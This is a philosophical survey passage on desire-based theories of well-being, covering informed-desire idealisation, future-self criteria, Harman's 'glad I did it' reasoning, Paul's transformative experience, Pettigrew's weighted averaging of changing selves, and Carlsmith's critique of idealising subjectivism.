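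Heathwood is the most explicit about selecting desires by kind. He counts a person's actual desires and rejects almost every restriction others have proposed, but he uses "desire" only for genuine attraction to something, not for a mere disposition to pursue it. In one of his examples, a smoker spends a month fighting constant cravings because he wants to protect his health. At every moment he most wants not to smoke, and he succeeds. At the end of the month, an unrelated aneurysm kills him. Throughout the month he got what he most wanted, yet he was miserable and would have been better off smoking.

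Full-information theorists and Heathwood both exclude the smoker's desire to abstain from the calculation, but for different reasons. Full-information theorists exclude it because he would not have wanted to abstain if he had foreseen the aneurysm. Heathwood excludes it because it was the wrong kind of desire from the start. The smoker was disposed to abstain, but only cigarettes attracted him.

Another of Heathwood's cases, which he takes from Fred Feldman, involves a desire that more information would not correct. Lois overhears a visitor in a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so comes to want not to be eaten by one. She knows it won't happen, and her day gets no better. But if every satisfied desire improves a life, Lois is now slightly better off than if she had not overheard the remark. A fully informed Lois would still want not to be eaten,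 so a theorist who wants to avoid this result must restrict which kinds of desire count.

Heathwood also uses attraction to avoid a dilemma he sees for other desire theorists. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five strangers. You preferred this outcome, but it surely wasn't the best one for you. Theorists who add up satisfied desires over a lifetime can explain why, because dying prevents you from satisfying more desires, but they must then say that Parfit's drug benefits you. Parfit suggested counting only preferences about one's life as a whole. This avoids that result but could get the trolley case wrong, since you may prefer, on the whole, the life that ends on the track. Heathwood thinks he can handle both cases, presumably because neither death nor the daily dose attracts you.

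He tries to show that the distinction is not ad hoc by describing how philosophers have used it in other fields. But his main evidence that it matters for well-being is that it gives plausible verdicts on the problem cases, and Enoch found this kind of support insufficient when idealisers relied on it. The distinction also makes the verdict depend on what attracts the person. If Parfit's drug made each dose look delightful in advance, the addict's desire would count. The desire of a sadist who is attracted to cruelty also counts.

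Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) explains the pineapple case without appealing to a better-informed version of the man. Lin's view, Same World Subjectivism, holds that whether something is good for you depends on your attitudes in the possible world where you get it. The man likes pineapple in the world where he eats it, and that is enough to make it good for him. The woman comes to dislike her marriage in the world where she marries her sweetheart, which counts against the marriage being good for her. Lin argues that his view respects both Railton's thought that a person's good must engage her and Sobel's thought that attitudes should respond to what an option is really like.

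No one in Lin's examples is better informed or more rational than an ordinary person. His rule still picks one set of attitudes over another, because it disregards the pineapple-eater's lack of interest in pineapple in a world where he never tries it. The choice matters most when an option changes what someone wants. Parfit's addict welcomes each dose in the world where he gets the injection, and the farm worker may approve of the city if she moves there and of the country if she stays.

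Dale Dorsey believes that subjectivism itself requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. He also believes that both sides have overlooked how many different purposes idealisation can serve. Lin replies that one of Dorsey's arguments does not establish that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes.

Lukas, in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, comes closest to counting every desire. He defends an unrestricted theory against the objection that some desires have nothing to do with a person's own life. Parfit's example was a man who meets a sick stranger, hopes that she recovers, and never hears of her again. If she recovers years later, an unrestricted theory implies that his life has gone better. This is hard to believe, though perhaps no harder than the claim that a fan gains nothing when her team wins. Theorists who have no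 rule about which desires count must accept this result, and most desire theorists prefer to adopt a rule despite its drawbacks.

### Agony next month

Objectivists can give an answer to Enoch's question that subjectivists cannot. If things are worth wanting because of what they are like, knowing more about them helps a person want the right things, just as a charged battery helps a watch show the right time. Parfit, whom Sobel lists among those who explicitly agreed with Enoch, took this as a sign that value does not come from desire. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued for the same conclusion from people's reasons to avoid pain.

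Parfit imagines knowing that some future event would cause him a period of agony. Even after deliberating as well as anybody could, with all the relevant facts, he has no desire to avoid it. Nor would the agony frustrate anything else he wants. Parfit argues that all subjective theories imply he has no reason to avoid the agony, and that they are false because everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.

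A subjectivist might object that no one is indifferent to his own future pain. Parfit could agree, since his argument concerns what a theory implies about such a person, not how many of them there are. The subjectivist might add that anyone who deliberates rationally cares about his own future pain. Parfit distinguished two meanings of "deliberates rationally". If it means reasoning without error from the facts, it is hard to see why that would make an indifferent person care. If it means caring about what one has reason to care about, the subjectivist is relying on an objectivist claim. Sobel replied that the person's dislike of the pain when it comes can give him a reason now. This avoids both problems, but it requires the subjectivist to count a response the person doesn't have yet.

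Parfit could also explain away much of subjectivism's appeal. Someone who likes lemon ice cream has a reason to choose it, and that reason seems clearly to come from a desire. Parfit thought it comes from enjoyment, and he distinguished liking a sensation while having it from wanting something. Agony, similarly, involves intensely disliking a sensation while it lasts. Sobel has argued that objectivists have no plausible alternative to giving desires authority in matters of mere taste. Whether liking is such an alternative depends on whether we can separate it from wanting the experience to continue.

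Objectivists also have to explain why truths about reasons fit our contingent lives so neatly. Jurjako finds this puzzling because he takes objectivism to mean that such truths are necessary and independent of minds, as mathematical truths are supposed to be. In an example he takes from another of his critics, Yifan Sun, a man has a reason to phone his mother when she is expecting his call. Jurjako thinks the man has this reason because he cares about her, and might not have it if she had treated him badly all his life. An objectivist can say that caring about someone necessarily gives a person reasons, but must then explain why or treat it as a basic truth. Pain is a better case for objectivists, because agony seems bad whatever else its victim cares about.

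### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares equally about his pleasures and pains in all parts of his future, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does. Beforehand, though, he would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, does not think he will be somebody else on that day, and would choose the same way after full reflection.

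Parfit thought that this man's preference was plainly irrational, because the mere fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less. If Parfit is right, a preference can be defective even though no information would change it and nothing in the person's outlook conflicts with it. A subjectivist who agrees that the preference is defective has to find a fault in how the man forms his desires, but Parfit constructed the example to have no such fault.

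Sharon Street defended subjectivism in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argued that readers condemn the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays too quickly because they do not imagine him in enough detail. If a colleague announced that he did not mind pain on Tuesdays, we would suspect that he was joking, confused or about to change his mind. Someone who really had this attitude, and whose other attitudes all fitted with it, would be much stranger than that colleague.

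In a typical week, he books the worse operation for Tuesday to save himself a little discomfort on Wednesday. He knows on Monday that he will beg the surgeon to stop, so he pays extra for a clinic that does not allow patients to cancel. He goes to bed cheerful, but at midnight his attitude to the coming hours changes completely, and he spends Tuesday in terror and then in agony. On Wednesday he remembers every minute of it, yet he would accept the same bargain for the following week. He has done this for years and has arranged his finances around it.

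For Street, a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own evaluative point of view. She accepts that a perfectly coherent man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would have no reason on Monday to avoid a painful operation on Tuesday. He seems to have a different kind of mind rather than to have made a mistake. We would have reasons to feel sorry for him, and perhaps to stop him, but these would come from what we care about.

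Street weakens the confident judgement on which Parfit relied, but it is less clear that she replaces it with a judgement in her own favour. People's intuitions often become uncertain when an example gets very strange, and uncertainty about whether the man is mistaken is not evidence that he isn't. An objectivist can also say that the extra detail makes the man look more mistaken, since it shows him arranging his own torture every week for almost no benefit.

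The detail also shows a conflict missing from the short version. The man is coherent at each moment, but on Monday he gives something up to prevent what he will want more than anything on Tuesday. A subjectivist can say he was mistaken not to take account on Monday of what he would want on Tuesday, without claiming that agony is bad whatever anyone wants. But she then needs a reason to let a desire he does not yet have count against the ones he has.

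## Should the desires of the future self decide?

Under a future-self criterion, the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays would avoid his weekly agony, because the desires he will have on Tuesday would determine what he does on Monday. This criterion seems to remove the need to describe an ideal adviser, since the later self is the same person, some years older.

The view that the future self's desires should decide has several versions. Ines, who is thirty, is deciding whether to spend five years at an Arctic weather station. On an equal-weight rule, she counts each desire she expects to have during her life as much as her present ones. On a fixed-date rule, she does whatever she will want at sixty to have done. On a gladness test, she asks only whether, if she goes, she will be glad she went.

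These rules can disagree. Ines now wants to stay near her friends. She expects to be homesick for most of the five years and proud of them for the rest of her life. The fixed-date rule favours going north. The equal-weight rule may favour staying, if the homesickness would be bad enough. The gladness test gives different answers for her third winter and the day she gets back, so it needs a date as well.

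The verdict can depend on which future self a theorist consults. Someone who gets a large tattoo at twenty-five might love it at thirty-five, hate it at fifty and feel fond of it at seventy. Consulting her at fifty would then give the opposite verdict from consulting her at seventy. Her oldest self has seen the most of her life, but has also forgotten much of it and has the fewest years left to enjoy or regret the tattoo.

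### Nagel on ignoring what you will want

The equal-weight rule avoids picking a date and resembles an old idea about prudence. Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, explains that this forbids a person to care less about a good just because of its date, but still allows her to treat different times differently for other reasons. She may save less for her nineties because she may not live that long, or spend more in her thirties because money will bring her more happiness then. She may also put the good years last, if a life that improves is better as a whole.

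Brink also points out that temporal neutrality doesn't specify what is good for a person. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good should care equally about her pleasures at forty and at seventy, but she can ignore what she will want at seventy unless getting it would please her. Neutrality supports the equal-weight rule only if we also assume that a person's good consists in satisfying her desires.

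Nagel made prudence a central topic of *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he argued that present desires cannot be the only source of reasons. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, lists the consequences that Nagel found absurd in a theory that recognises no other source:

- A person may have reason to prepare for something that she foresees having reason not to do.
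- She may have no reason to prepare for something that she knows she will want to do.
- She may have reason to do something that she foresees having reason to undo.

For example, Hugo will move to Lisbon in March and knows that he will then badly want to talk to his neighbours. In January, he has no interest in Portuguese or in how he will feel in March. If only present desires give reasons, he has no reason to study Portuguese until he arrives, when it will be too late to be ready.

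Nagel thought that a theory with this result condones the false belief that one's future self is less real than one's present self. He called this mistake a kind of dissociation, in which someone fails to see the present as just one time among others. He concluded that reasons are timeless, so if Hugo will have a reason to speak Portuguese in March, he already has a reason in January to make sure that he can.

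As MacIntosh presents Nagel's view, reasons depend on which states of affairs would be good, and a desire matters only because it can affect which ones are. Hugo's wish to chat with his neighbours presumably does. Parfit's addict will want a dose tomorrow morning, but it doesn't follow that supplying the dose would be good. Nagel's argument therefore implies that we should heed the reasons we will have, but we still need to know which of our future desires will provide them.

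Some critics deny that being the same person over time means having the same reasons. In *Nagel's Internalism*, Adrian Piper grants that someone may be the same person later but denies that this makes her later interests her interests now, since people can change their minds about very important matters without becoming someone else. MacIntosh argues that a person can serve her present values now and her later values later, because she never has to obey both at once. This holds even if she knows that one of her values will change to its opposite as she grows older.

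MacIntosh gives foreseen desires an indirect role. In one example, a woman most wants a career that demands total commitment, but she expects to long for children in a few years and expects that longing to ruin such a career. She should train for something less demanding, or she may end up in temporary jobs. She plans around her future longing as she would around a force of nature, without treating it as a reason in itself.

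This reply makes it hard to accuse her of thinking her future self is unreal. She is certain the longing will come, which is why she plans for it. She just doesn't share it yet, much as she might believe in her neighbour's passion for motorbikes without caring whether he gets one. Nagel could say that fully recognising the neighbour's reality means seeing his reasons as reasons too, and he did argue for altruism along those lines. But his case for prudence would then depend on a premise at least as controversial as prudence itself.

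### Self-interest and present aims

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit contrasted two theories of what a person has most reason to do. On the self-interest theory, it is whatever would be best for her over her whole life. On the present-aim theory, it depends on her aims at the time she acts. On the simplest version of the present-aim theory, she has most reason to fulfil her present desires. A deliberative version idealises those desires first. A critical version adds that some desires are irrational and that others may be rationally required.

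Acting on present aims is different from caring only about the present. Parfit imagined being in agony that would end forever after one more minute. If he pressed a button, the agony would stop at once but return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about how she feels now should press it. On the present-aim theory, someone who now most wants to avoid fifty years of agony shouldn't.

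A defender of the self-interest theory can argue that the force of a reason extends over time. A woman will have reasons to fulfil her later desires, so she has those reasons already, and she should do whatever best fulfils all her desires throughout her life, which is the equal-weight rule again. In a passage that Brink quotes, Parfit objected that the theory can be attacked from two sides. If my desires at seventy give me reasons at thirty, someone may ask why my neighbour's desires don't give me reasons too. I could answer that his desires are not mine. But at thirty I could say much the same about my desires at seventy, because I don't have them yet.

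Brink answers that a person who makes a sacrifice for her own future gets something back. If I have a tooth filled to avoid worse pain later, I bear the pain and get the benefit, whereas if I give something up for my neighbour, he benefits and I may get nothing. A critic could say that my present self is never repaid, because a later self gets the benefit. Brink replies that a momentary self doesn't last long enough to act or to be repaid, and that longer stretches of a life overlap too much for anyone to say which stretch is owed what. He thinks the whole person bears the cost and receives the benefit, and that her present self acts on her behalf as officials act for a nation.

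This works well for dentistry, because the patient dislikes pain both now and later. It works less well when a person's values change. For example, a young violinist might expect to crave luxury in old age, although she now thinks that a luxurious life would be empty. If she sells her violin and invests the money, she will later receive the benefit, but she sees no value in it when she makes the sacrifice. To know whether she gained overall, we would have to weigh the music she misses at twenty-five against the comforts she enjoys at seventy, and we can't work out how to do that just from the fact that she is one person.

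Parfit also distrusted arbitrary lines in time. He imagined a man who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year, but only half as much about anything later. The man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. A fixed-date rule draws a line at least as sharp, since it could let a woman's wishes at sixty decide everything while giving no weight to her wishes at fifty-nine.

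*Parfit's P* quotes Parfit's conclusion that we should accept the critical version of the present-aim theory. He noted that this version could require everyone to care equally about all parts of their lives, though not necessarily to care about their lives more than anything else. That requirement would give Hugo a reason to learn Portuguese in January. But he would have this reason whether or not he cared about March, so a subjectivist can't accept the requirement without explaining which of Hugo's own concerns it comes from.

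### Can a subjectivist count future desires?

Sobel thinks that a person's future dislike of pain can give her a reason now. He relies on the principle that if someone will later have a reason to get something, she already has a reason to help bring that about. He compares this with the principle that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the necessary means. In his view, both principles direct a person towards actions that would serve her own concerns, without adding new ones.

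Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, finds this circular. Sobel has to show that the concerns Hugo should serve in January include the ones he will have in March. It isn't enough that both sets of concerns are Hugo's, since his birthday ten years from now is also his, and he needn't celebrate it today.

Shemmer also thinks the principle asks too much. He imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and devote himself to getting rich. He doesn't consider that pursuit illegitimate, but it doesn't attract him now, and he doubts that he must now spend time and effort helping his future self make money.

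The principle does not specify how much a future reason weighs. Shemmer sees no good argument for giving it, say, half the weight of a present reason rather than two thirds. Equal weight looks less arbitrary, but he says nobody gives future reasons as much weight as present ones, so Sobel would have to call everyone irrational. Sobel could accept this, because a standard can be correct even if everybody falls short of it. Shemmer replies that when we see how differently people treat their futures, we rarely think they are ignoring their reasons.

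Most subjectivists hold that only present desires are a basic source of reasons, a view Shemmer calls currentism. They can still explain much of ordinary prudence, because many people now want their future to go well. If a person's well-being consists in getting what she wants, then in caring about her future well-being she also cares about satisfying her future desires. But her concern for the future may be weaker than her wish for a cigarette, even after she has had time to think it over, and we often think she should resist the cigarette anyway.

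Shemmer shares the currentist view and tries to explain this. In his example, twenty-year-old Ilya plans a two-week road trip with friends. He knows that social pressure distorts people's sense of what is important to them, so before he leaves he decides to treat his future reasons as very important. He protects this policy as a constitution protects certain laws. A strong enough combination of reasons could overturn it, but an ordinary wish to please his friends cannot, even during a long drive with plenty of time to reconsider. When his friends urge him to drive faster, he refuses because of the agony an accident might cause him.

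Ilya is more likely to act on what he really cares about if he keeps to the policy. This explains why future desires can seem to have authority over present ones. But all the authority comes from Ilya's present concerns, so the future self doesn't decide, and the theory has to distinguish his true concerns from those he only seems to have in a car full of friends. Shemmer lists anger, fear, social pressure and temptation among the causes of distortion. But fear can also show someone what matters to him, and Ilya may find out on the trip that he cares more about his friends than he had thought.

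Such a policy doesn't help someone who is genuinely indifferent. Shemmer opens with a young mountaineer who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff without a rope and says he couldn't care less about spending the rest of his life in a wheelchair. If he has described his concerns correctly, the theory seems to give him no reason to use a rope.

### Desires that no later self shares

If desires count equally whenever a person has them, past desires should count as well. Brandt used this implication to criticise theories that aim to satisfy a person's desires over a lifetime. He imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. At fifty, he no longer wants to. Hardly anyone would think the ride is good for him because he once wanted it.

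The boy's age is only part of the explanation. Brandt also described a man who rejected religion and for most of his life wanted no priest called when he was dying, but who weakened on his deathbed and asked for one. Some people think his decades of conviction should count against a request made in his last hours, and others think only the request matters. Brandt saw no satisfactory way to add up desires that change like this, and he took that as a reason to aim at people's happiness instead.

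If every past desire counted, a childhood wish to become a fireman would give an adult some reason to join the fire brigade. To avoid this, Sobel suggests counting only desires about the time at which they are held. The child's wish would not count, because it was about a later time. Shemmer objects that this excludes far too much, because his present desire to dance tonight is also about a later time.

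Parfit offered a more promising distinction. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence, so the person wants the thing only if she still wants it when the time comes. The boy's desire to ride the roller coaster was presumably like this. The sceptic's desire was not, since he wanted his friends to keep priests away even if he later asked for one. This explains why we can disregard the boy's old desire but hesitate to disregard the sceptic's. The distinction also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a man wanted at twenty to become a poet, whatever he might later prefer, and is now a contented accountant with no interest in poetry. His old desire still seems to give him some reason to write poems.

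A future-self criterion avoids these problems by ignoring past desires. But Ines's present desires will also be past one day. If a desire stops counting when its owner gives it up, what Ines wants now for her old age counts only if she still wants it when she is old. She could not bind her later self in the way the sceptic tried to. Anyone who thinks the sceptic's friends should at least hesitate before sending for the priest must reject the rule that the latest self decides.

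### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes choosing one evening between working on her paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. This reasoning seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl can argue in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she will love the child and so be glad she had it.

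Harman uses "being glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which needn't involve feeling happy. She sets aside cases where the later preference is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence, such as when a drug makes people delighted with terrible choices. The young mother has no false beliefs. She can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, and still not wish she had waited. Harman thinks this preference is entirely reasonable, but that the girl who relied on it beforehand still reasoned badly.

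The girl's reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no worse informed and no worse a judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, so you can treat a later self who knows at least as much as you do as an expert. But what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love. The girl doesn't yet have the child she will love as a mother, so she lacks what will make the later preference reasonable.

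A person's preferences can also reasonably change without anyone new entering their life. In a case Harman takes from Parfit, a patient faces either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday, anyone would choose the Sunday operation. But a patient who wakes on Sunday, unable to remember whether he has had the operation, will hope he had the worse one on Saturday, because then it would be over. Harman thinks this hope can be reasonable on Sunday, though it would be absurd to choose the Saturday operation on Thursday because of it.

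Harman's most controversial case concerns the parents of a deaf baby. If they decline a cochlear implant, deafness will shape the child's character, interests and friendships, and they will come to love the adult their child becomes. They will then be glad they declined. Harman denies that this shows they should decline. She also claims that being deaf is worse than being hearing, which many deaf people reject. However, her objection depends only on the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to share their later preference now. She doesn't think deaf adults are mistaken to be glad that nobody cured them as babies.

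The girl could reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. If she waits, she will love the child she has later and be glad she waited. This proves that the reasoning goes wrong somewhere, but Harman thinks it doesn't explain why, since people often take being glad either way as a sign that both choices are fine. Harman thinks one of the girl's choices is plainly unreasonable.

Comparing how glad the girl would be in each case doesn't help, as Harman shows with another example. Mary can barely support her four children, and a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, and if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent. If she should choose whichever option would leave her gladder, she should have a fifth child, and presumably a sixth for the same reason.

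Harman leaves open a more cautious rule, which tells people to do something if they would reasonably be glad to have done it and reasonably regret not doing it. The cases so far don't refute it, because the person in them is glad either way. The rule would fail if people could form reasonable aversions to the right choice, as they form reasonable attachments after the wrong one, but Harman has no clear example of this.

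On this account, working on the paper would make things better in ways the person deciding should care about, which explains both why she should do it and why she would be glad she did. Her future gladness is therefore good evidence about what she should do. It isn't good evidence if it would come from love for a particular person, or from her inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

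Objectivists can easily accept this explanation. But for subjectivists who think that satisfied desires make a life good, future gladness is more than evidence. Harman notes that on such a view, a choice is right because the person's desires will be satisfied afterwards. These subjectivists then need another explanation of the girl's mistake. They could point to her present desires, such as a wish to finish school, but this won't work for a girl who wants a baby more.

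### Not knowing who you will become

Harman gives an example that involves no new person, in which she considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She imagines that she doesn't mind her own laziness and likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and make her value those changes. She thinks it would be a mistake to enlist because she would later value them, although the reasoning may look good. The farm worker who would come to approve of wherever she lived is in a similar position, because her choice also produces the standards by which she later judges it.

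The recruit at least knows what she will come to value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discussed choices in which people often can't know this. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches what no description could, as the experiences Sobel had in mind do. It is personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. Tasting durian for the first time is normally only epistemically transformative, while becoming a parent can be both.

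Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires all say that they love their new lives and would never go back. But they judge as vampires, and you can't imagine well enough what it is like to be one. Even if you could, you would still have to decide whether to go by your present horror of drinking blood or your future enjoyment of it. Sobel's conflicting informed selves raise the same problem, because you can know both points of view without knowing which should prevail.

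Not every unfamiliar experience raises this problem. People can know that a broken leg is worth avoiding without having had one. A woman who has no children can also learn from surveys how many parents are content. Paul worries that if she relies on such figures, she ignores her own view of what would matter in her life. Even if the figures are perfect, parents may be content partly because parenthood changed what they want. She would then still have to decide how much their contentment should mean to someone who wants other things.

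Paul suggests that a person can choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life will be like, including what she will come to want. She then doesn't have to predict her later preferences. But the decision now depends on a present desire for discovery, which some people lack, and curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child if there are few other reasons to have one.

### Averaging over selves

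In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person with changing values somewhat like a group whose members disagree. She gives each option a weighted average of the values that her different selves place on it, rather than letting one self decide. Past selves can have some weight too, so Pettigrew can handle cases like the sceptic's.

Leila is choosing between careers in engineering and nursing. She now rates engineering at 8 and nursing at 3. If she chose engineering, it would disappoint her slightly, and her later self would rate it at 6. If she chose nursing, she would come to like it more, and her later self would rate it at 9. If we ignore her past selves and give her later self a weight *w* between 0 and 1, her present self has weight 1 − *w*.

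- Career A scores 8(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 8 − 2*w*.
- Career B scores 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*.

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.625. Below that, engineering wins, and above it, nursing wins.

| Weight on the later self | Career A | Career B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | A |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6 | A |
| 0.625 | 6.75 | 6.75 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 6.5 | 7.5 | B |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | B |

Leila's ratings are the same in every row, so which of her desires prevail depends only on the weight. Choosing an even split still means choosing engineering, even though the split sounds fair.

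Leila could set the weight by how long each outlook would last. If she expects her present outlook to last one more year and the later one to last forty, the later self gets a weight of 40/41, or about 0.98, and nursing wins. Or she could set it by how much each later self resembles her. In a passage that Brink quotes and rejects, Parfit argued that a person can rationally care less about a future self to whom she is less psychologically connected. Suppose engineering would change Leila little and nursing would change her a lot, so she gives the later engineer a weight of 0.6 and the later nurse 0.2. Engineering then scores 6.8 and nursing 4.2. This method gives a later self less weight the more a choice has changed her, for better or worse.

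The calculation also assumes that all the selves use the same scale, so that a 9 from the nurse means three times as much as a 3 from Leila today. As with Greaves and Lederman's Emily and Faruk, preferences alone can't guarantee this, because someone who doubled all her ratings would still make the same choices. Nursing might make Leila more effusive, so that her 9 would be worth only 4.5 on her present scale. Nursing would then score 3 + 1.5*w*, which is lower than engineering's 8 − 2*w* for every weight from 0 to 1, even if only the later selves' ratings counted.

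One remedy is to rescale each self's ratings so that the best life she can imagine gets 10 and the worst gets 0. But this assumes that every self has equally much at stake, which would be false if Leila became a placid person who didn't mind much what happened to her. Another remedy is to find something that matters equally to her at every age, such as avoiding toothache, and measure everything else against it. Someone would still have to judge that toothache matters equally to Leila the student and Leila the nurse. Leila is better placed to judge this than Emily is to judge Faruk, because she will remember how much she once cared about engineering, although being a nurse may affect how she remembers it.

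Even with a shared scale, the average can't distinguish learning from addiction. You might rate a life without Parfit's drug at 8 both now and later, and a life with it at 1 now. After the injection, a strong craving would make you rate the life with the drug at 10. If the later self has weight *w*, that life scores 1 + 9*w*, which is more than 8 once *w* is above about 0.78. A high weight therefore favours the injection, just as it favours nursing for Leila. Designers of AI systems face this problem when a system can change the preferences it serves.

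*Desire's Own Reasons* distinguishes satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it, which suggests a way to tell the two changes apart. Someone can get what she wanted and find it disappointing. On this view, a change of desire is for the better if the new desire is more likely to satisfy the person when she gets what she wants. Leila finds nursing fulfilling, while the addict's dose gives him no pleasure. But coming to want a drug that made every dose blissful would also pass the test, and the test doesn't favour either of the farm worker's options if she would be equally satisfied in the city and in the country.

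## Can a procedure be chosen without choosing among desires?

It is hard to find a rule that respects the changes nursing would make to Leila's desires but discounts the changes the injection makes to the addict's. Idealisers hope that a procedure can separate the two cases. Desires would count if they came from a suitable course of learning and reflection, and an injection is not one. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks how anyone could decide which course is suitable.

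Carlsmith examines idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealisation procedure. The word "because" means that her informed approval makes the thing valuable, whereas an objectivist could treat that approval as mere evidence of value. Carlsmith had long treated this view as something like his best guess about value, so he is criticising a view he would like to keep.

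### What idealisation has to work on

Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" into the part of its design that sets its goals. An engineer could make Clippy far cleverer and better informed, then read that part to check that the goal had stayed the same. But she could find out what Clippy values by reading that part at the start, so she wouldn't need to idealise anything.

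Carlsmith assumes that people have no such part, and that their beliefs, habits and desires form a tangle. An idealiser wants to turn this tangle into something as definite as Clippy's goal. She can't test a procedure by checking that it preserves the person's values, because on her view those values are whatever the procedure produces. She also can't test it against independent facts about value, because subjectivists, as Enoch stressed, deny that there are any.

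Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that was built by mischievous aliens and feels nothing. Correcting Alfred's belief is enough to fix his mistake, as it was for the man who mistook petrol for gin. Carlsmith suspects that idealising subjectivism gets much of its appeal from easy cases like this, although idealisers want it to handle far more, including the next three cases. Betty is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice, and would reject the passion if she knew where it came from. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit but fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't.

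Each of these three people has to give something up, and a fact about the world doesn't obviously settle what. A different Betty might learn that she took up the cause to impress Beatrice, laugh, and keep campaigning.

### Galaxy Joe and the novel

Carlsmith thinks a fully informed mind would be more like a god than an ordinary person with a few improvements, which is how idealisers often write about it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines that compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe warily says that it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks the short answer to whether it is conscious is no.

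Suppose the actual Joe can create either this world or one full of puppies playing in the grass. He feels drawn to the puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculous mistake. If the actual Joe went through the procedure that produces galaxy Joe, he would come to agree. He can know this and still wonder whether to trust the procedure, because a blow to the head or brainwashing could also produce a successor who was sure of his new values.

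Books can raise the same doubt. Suppose a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Today you might call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel you would say it had shown you a more compelling way to live. If an idealiser puts the novel on your reading list, you become an egoist, unless something you read later changes you back. If she leaves it off, she protects your altruism by keeping something from you, which is awkward for anyone who defines your values by full information.

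Carlsmith also describes machines that give people intense bliss. Regular users come to see time in the machine as the highest good, because it rewards their brains in the same way as travel, good food and romantic love, only more strongly. An idealiser who dismisses the machine as an addiction therefore has to explain why falling in love is not also an addiction.

One way to tell persuasion from manipulation is to ask whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. An orator who could talk you into anything fails this test, and so does a pattern of pixels with the same power. But people's love for their home town also fails, since most of them would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The egoist novel may pass, because it could convert people through its content. Given Enoch's argument, a subjectivist also cannot object that the orator is an unreliable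 guide to what is valuable.

### Leaving the person's attitudes out of it

Carlsmith sees only a few ways to choose the procedure. An idealiser can justify it without mentioning the person's attitudes, by appealing to the person's actual attitudes, or by appealing to the attitudes the person would have after being idealised.

Full information is the best candidate for a requirement that can be justified without appealing to anyone's attitudes. One argument for it is that it prevents mistakes about means, but Carlsmith finds another more appealing. Someone who knows everything has learned all she can from the world, so she has no reason to wait for more information before deciding, and the rest is up to her.

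Subjectivists usually hold that facts alone can't determine what people should want for its own sake. If the facts a woman has now don't settle whether solitude matters more than company, the remaining facts won't either. The problem is that even when she knows exactly what each would be like, she will still have to settle the conflict herself. The order in which she learned the facts may also have affected which way she leans, as it did for Nadia with her two memoirs.

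Giving some creatures full information may also be the wrong way to idealise them. If we added knowledge to an ant until it had a godlike mind, few people would let that mind decide what the ant truly values. Someone deciding whether to put down an old dog doesn't ask what the dog would think if it were omniscient. Carlsmith offers this only as a hazy worry, but an idealiser should still be able to explain why galaxy Joe has more authority over Joe than the godlike mind has over the ant.

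Many philosophers would use reflective equilibrium to resolve conflicts that information leaves open. In this method, a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that we must first ask which judgements to admit. A permissive answer is to admit all of them, including those a person makes when she is furious. She then has to decide how far to trust a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition. Giovanni could drop his intuition about the distant child, or decide that distance matters after all.

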